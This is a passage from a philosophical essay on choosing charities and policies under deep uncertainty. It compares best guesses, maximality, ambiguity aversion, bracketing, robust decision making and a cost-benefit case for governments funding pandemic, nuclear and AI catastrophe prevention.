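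The philosopher John Broome recommends this approach for climate policy, where the evidence does not fix the probabilities either. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, thinks this kind of answer understates people's ignorance. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, add a worry they find among policy analysts, that the option that looks best on one person's best guess may be disastrous on other probabilities the evidence allows. The result can also depend heavily on whose guess is used. If two donors with the same evidence give the favourable end weights of 5 and 15 per cent, the first would expect B to lose 4,500 lives and the second would expect it to save 6,500.

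Defenders of best guesses reply that the donor has to choose anyway, so she may as well use the number she finds most plausible. The forum post *Should you go with your best guess?* disputes that she has no real alternative, and defends indeterminate degrees of belief as a rational way to represent some uncertainty. But it grants that this alone need not greatly change which causes people should support. Much depends on the decision rule used with those beliefs.

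### Maximality

Under maximality, a person may choose an option if no other option is better under every probability in her set. B is better than A at one end of B's probability range and worse at the other, so the donor may choose either. She may not keep the money and save nobody, because A is better under every probability. But improving A often doesn't change which options she may choose. Even if A saved 50,000 lives for certain, she could still choose B.

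Mogensen shows how little guidance maximality gives when every option has uncertain long-run effects. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which at the time saved a young child's life for about $4,500, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends an average of about $7,500 granting a critically ill child's wish. Like Greaves, he points to the disputed effects of bednets on later populations, and he adds that these effects could slightly raise or lower the risk of extinction. He concludes that some reasonable probabilities favour Make-A-Wish, so maximality permits a person who wants only to do the most good to support either charity.

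The same can happen to Grant A if it might also raise or lower the chance of extinction by up to 10⁻¹³. Its expected effect then ranges from 800 lives lost to 1,200 saved, so the donor may keep her money.

Mogensen admits he cannot prove that a reasonable person's probabilities must be spread so widely, and he relies largely on intuition. He is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, but knows of no decision theory that supports them and adequately accounts for long-run uncertainty. He expects efforts to prevent extinction to face the same difficulty, because there is little good evidence that they work.

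The philosopher Adam Elga raised a well-known objection to maximality. Suppose the probability of a claim might be anything from 20 to 80 per cent. One bet pays $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. A second bet has the same payoffs with true and false swapped. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5. But each bet alone has an expected value between −$5 and $10, so maximality permits a person to refuse the first and then the second.

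One reply, drawing on work by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, is that people should judge whole plans. Refusing both bets is worse than accepting both, whatever the probability, so a sensible person rules out refusing both at the start. The drawback is that someone may refuse the second bet if they accepted the first but not if they refused the first, even though the second bet's payoffs are the same in both cases.

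Maximality can also permit an option that is not the best on any probability. Suppose the donor could split her money between the grants, but the extra administration would mean saving ten fewer lives. Splitting would then save 90 lives plus half of whatever B achieves. On every probability, at least one of the undivided grants does better than splitting, but neither does better on every probability, so maximality permits splitting. A stricter rule, which philosophers call the liberal rule, permits only options that are best on at least one probability. Mogensen is reluctant to adopt it, partly because it conflicts with the common, and possibly rational, preference for Ellsberg's first urn on both colours.

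Mogensen and Thorstad object more broadly that maximality gives a single extreme probability too much power. If a million probabilities in the set favoured B and one favoured A, the donor would still be free to choose A. This is why Greaves and MacAskill's defence of AI work relies on denying that a reasonable set includes the lowest values. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, consider that overconfident, because efforts to prevent a catastrophe can backfire in so many ways. In the two-grant example, B would become the only permissible choice if the bottom of its range moved from a rise of 10⁻¹² to a fall of just over 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, and nobody can estimate a grant's effect that precisely.

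### Ambiguity aversion and the worst case

Ambiguity-averse people would rather not bet on unknown probabilities, and many people feel this way about Ellsberg's second urn. The strictest ambiguity-averse rule ranks options by their lowest expected value across the probabilities in the set. A's lowest expected value is 200 lives saved and B's is 10,000 lives lost, so the donor chooses A.

Mogensen thinks rationality may permit such pessimism but surely does not require it. Under this rule, the donor would have to choose A even if B's range ran from 199 lives saved to ten million. The rule can also require people to pay to avoid free information. A milder version takes a weighted average of the worst and best expected values, and it ranks B higher unless the worst gets more than about 91 per cent of the weight. Mogensen and Thorstad object that this version still ignores every probability between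 the two ends.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that ambiguity aversion can also favour reducing existential risk, depending partly on what the donor is cautious about. Suppose the chance of extinction might be 1 per cent or 10 per cent. If it is 1 per cent, B backfires and raises the risk by 10⁻¹². If it is 10 per cent, B works and lowers the risk by 10⁻¹¹. The 10 per cent case is worse for the world, and in that case B saves 100,000 expected lives while A saves 200. A donor who wants the worst case for the world to be as good as possible therefore chooses B. A donor who mainly wants to avoid doing harm herself chooses A, because B might backfire.

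Caution about the world seems the more impartial attitude, since future people gain nothing from a donor's record of having done no harm. But it favours B only because B works where the danger is greatest. If B backfired in that case instead, both donors would choose A, and we have no more evidence about where B works and where it backfires than about its average effect.

### Setting aside what nobody can judge

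Many people would compare Mogensen's two charities by their effects on the children and ignore the speculation about population. Kollin and colleagues turn this reaction into a theory called bracketing, in which a person sets aside the effects she is clueless about and bases her decision on the rest.

In their version of the case, bednets bring 10 units of benefit to one child and a wish brings 1 unit to another. Future generations lose 100 units if resources run out and gain 50 if they do not. The chance of running out is 30 per cent if the donor supports Make-A-Wish, and anything from 30 to 80 per cent if she supports bednets. When everyone is counted, Make-A-Wish has an expected value of 6 units and bednets have one between −60 and 15, so neither charity is better across the whole range of probabilities. Nobody can tell which charity is better for future generations, so the donor sets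 future generations aside, compares the 10 units for one child with the 1 unit for the other, and chooses bednets.

Grant B might raise or lower future people's chances of existing, but she sets those people aside and chooses grant A. B also affects the eight billion people now alive, though even at best it would save less than a tenth of a life among them in expectation.

Kollin and colleagues consider two ways to decide what to set aside. In the bottom-up version, the donor takes each beneficiary separately and ignores everyone for whom she cannot tell which option is better. This can lead her to choose a project that is certain to save far fewer people. Suppose one project saves one person in village X, plus ten people in village Y if the wind blows east or ten in village Z if it blows west. Another project saves twenty people in Z if the wind blows east or twenty in Y if it blows west.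 If the donor has no idea which way the wind will blow, she cannot tell which project is better for the people in Y or for those in Z. She then ignores both villages and chooses the first project for the sake of the one person in X, although it saves only eleven people and the second saves twenty.

They therefore prefer a top-down version, in which the donor looks for the largest groups for whom she can compare the options. The three villages together form such a group, so she chooses the second project. With the grants, she still chooses A, because A is better on every probability for many groups, such as its 200 beneficiaries together with a trillion future people, and B is for none.

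Both versions can produce circular rankings, because the donor may set aside different people in each comparison. She might prefer one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. She could then make a series of swaps and end up with a slightly worse version of what she had at the start. Kollin and colleagues propose that she first discard any plan that is worse than another workable plan when everyone is counted, and use bracketing only to choose among the rest. This prevents that loss, but they are not confident that it is the best way to extend their theory, especially when the donor could gather more information before choosing.

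Another objection is that effects on some people do not cancel out just because we cannot compare them. The philosopher Brian Hedden has argued, against a related principle, that a small benefit to somebody else need not decide such a case, because the other effects were never equally balanced. Kollin and colleagues reply that this assumes the very view of reasons they reject. They may be right, but the case for bracketing then rests mainly on its agreement with common sense. Common sense is fairly clear in the cases of bednets and wishes, but less clear on whether to ignore 10¹⁶ people because nobody knows whether a grant would help or harm them.

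Kollin and colleagues think their theory favours causes with near-term benefits. A reader of the forum post *Bracketing cluelessness* objects that people who work on AI risk often expect AI to endanger bednet recipients soon, so a donor cannot set that danger aside along with the far future. If Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion AI programme lowered the risk by the assumed 1 in 100,000, it would save about a third as many people now alive as bednets would. If it lowered the risk by more than about 1 in 32,000, it would save more people now alive than bednets would.

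Philosophers have not settled the matter. The EA Forum's essay competition on cluelessness drew 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, August 2026). Thornley won first prize for a challenge to the argument from unawareness, and a defence of bottom-up bracketing shared second prize. The judges were Mogensen and two of the four people who developed the theory.

### Robust decision making

Policy analysts have their own methods for deep uncertainty. One of the best known is robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed around 2000. It is mainly a way to test and improve plans before choosing between them.

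*Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, an article from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, illustrates the method with a flood wall. Planners test each design against many possible futures, perhaps to find the design that makes flooding least likely. They may use the results to change the wall's layout or to choose which futures to study more closely. They then repeat the analysis until they understand the main trade-offs.

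Mogensen and Thorstad give an example from climate policy. In 2000, David Robalino and Robert Lempert studied whether governments should add subsidies for energy-efficient technology to a carbon tax. They built a computer model of many different energy users and used data and theory to limit the model's inputs to plausible ranges. A search program then picked 1,611 combinations of inputs to represent the much larger number of possible futures.

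Robalino and Lempert varied the five inputs that mattered most and tested a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two in each scenario. They scored each policy by its regret, or how far it fell short of the best policy in that scenario. The combination could do better than the tax alone if energy users differed in their preferences and either the technologies improved with wider use or people learned about them by adopting them. Analysts using this method finish by searching the remaining possibilities for futures in which their advice would fail.

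When these analysts recommend a rule for the final choice, they often favour robust satisficing. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, explain it as deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances. Which of the two grants the donor chooses therefore depends on what she counts as good enough. Suppose she gives equal weight to equal parts of B's range. If her standard is saving at least 100 expected lives, A always meets it and B meets it in about 91 per cent of the range, so she chooses A. If her standard is at least 1,000, A never meets it and B does in 90 per cent of the range, so she chooses B.

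Analysts could instead ask how often each option is the best, but the answer would depend on how they list the options. Suppose a combined climate policy is best under 60 per cent of the probability assignments and a tax is best under 40 per cent. If the analysts list two versions of the combined policy, each might be best under only 30 per cent, and the tax would be best most often. Mogensen and Thorstad note that asking whether an option is good enough avoids this problem, provided the standard is fixed. They therefore advise against the usual practice of defining "good enough" by regret, which is how far an option falls short of the best one available. If a runaway greenhouse effect were going to make Earth uninhabitable whatever anyone did, every policy would have zero regret and so count as good enough.

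They also worry that the method relies on the precise probabilities it is supposed to avoid. A donor who says that B is good enough in 91 per cent of its range has weighted each part of that range. If she treats those weights as chances, she can average them and get a best guess of 45,000 lives again. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest replying that none of the probabilities in her set is the correct one, so the weights are not chances of being correct. This reply is much less convincing when analysts count scenarios, because exactly one scenario will come true.

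Searching for ways a plan could fail may be the most useful part of the method for existential risk, because it can improve the options. Suppose the donor discovers that B backfires only if its researchers publish dangerous details. A more secretive version might lower the risk of extinction by at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ and at most 10⁻¹², which would save between 300 and 10,000 expected lives. Its best result is a tenth of B's, but it is better than A under every probability in this range, and none of the rules in this section favours A over it.

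We can't be sure that such a search has found every way a plan might fail over thousands of years. Robalino and Lempert had data for many of their inputs, such as the amount of carbon in the air before industrialization. Anyone modelling the year 5000 has to guess what the dangers will be and how wide a range to give each input, so even a million simulated futures could all leave out the development that matters most.

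Mogensen and Thorstad also note that the methods are too new for anyone to have observed their long-term effects, and that existing studies look at how decision-makers use and view them. The methods are better suited to plans that people can correct as they learn, such as a flood wall that can be raised if the sea rises faster than expected.

### A case for people now alive

Governments can avoid some of these problems by asking only whether preventing catastrophes benefits people now alive enough to justify the cost. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that it does, using the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies apply to road safety and pollution.

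They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They take Ord's figures of 10 per cent for AI and 3 per cent for engineered pandemics over the next hundred years, and add his 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war, which humanity might survive. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17 per cent a century, or 1.85 per cent a decade. An average American then has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

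Shulman and Thornley propose a programme that includes vaccine research, better protective equipment, safer laboratories, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population of under nine billion, a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the programme would save

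0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 180,000 American lives

in expectation. To put a price on this, agencies estimate how much people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $7 million to save one life on average. That is the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, and it makes the lives worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the benefit arrives only after ten years and discount it by 7 per cent a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80 per cent of that goes to Americans who are already alive, so the programme passes the test even if nobody else counts.

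These inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. If the reduction is that large, and we use the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or twenty times the cost.

This argument does not depend on q or V, so it avoids the disputes about washing out, future population and whether a longer future would be good, but it still depends on Δp. On the cautious inputs, the programme breaks even if it lowers the decade's risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or 1 in 1,600. That is a thirtieth of the risk if Ord's estimates are right, but a third of it if the true risk is ten times lower. To defend their figure of 0.1 points, Shulman and Thornley imagine a large set of worlds that fit the evidence and claim that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe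 in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but the claim that the programme meets it is a judgement. If the evidence were consistent with any reduction from zero to 0.5 points, maximality would again permit a government to fund the programme or not.

The evidence is better for pandemics, which account for about $300 billion of the $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century, and by one estimate COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent is therefore worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures cost per year. This calculation does not require forecasting an unprecedented disaster, although the size of the reduction is still an estimate.

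AI has no such record, but the programme budgets at most $10 billion for it. If we use the cautious inputs, that spending pays for itself if it lowers the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000.

### How much of the longtermist programme this supports

Shulman and Thornley argue that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave overwhelming weight to future generations. The first government would already fund the most effective measures, and further measures would achieve less because they overlap with those. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1 per cent. If safer research halves the first chance, the risk falls by half a percentage point. If wastewater monitoring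 then halves the second, the risk falls by only a quarter of a point.

They also think voters would reject a strong longtermist policy, because it could justify higher taxes and cuts to pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in risk. They want longtermists to commit to the cost-benefit standard in politics, so that other people need not fear what longtermists would do with power.

Some longtermist projects do not meet that standard. A refuge where a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation might greatly reduce existential risk, but it would save hardly anyone now alive. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them out of moral concern. An average of $5 from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists could persuade people to pay, and they cite a survey in which 23 per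 cent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. That share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers asked respondents to consider the long-term consequences.

The claim that little risk reduction would be lost is hard to check because Shulman and Thornley do not estimate the loss. The claim also would not satisfy someone who accepts the longtermist's numbers. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, losing a one-in-a-million reduction in risk means losing ten billion lives in expectation.

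The argument is also about governments, and a private donor could accept all of it and still give to bednets. Lowering the chance of five billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves five million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each, which is twenty times the cost of saving a life with bednets. If the reduction is 0.5 points, each life costs $16,000, still four times as much as with bednets. Some parts of the programme may cost much less per life saved, but at its average cost the programme is good value only for a government that already spends millions of dollars to save one citizen's life.

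The argument does not strengthen the case for Grant B. If only the eight billion people now alive count, B would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 1 in 40 million to match A's 200 lives, but it could lower that risk by at most 1 in 100 billion.
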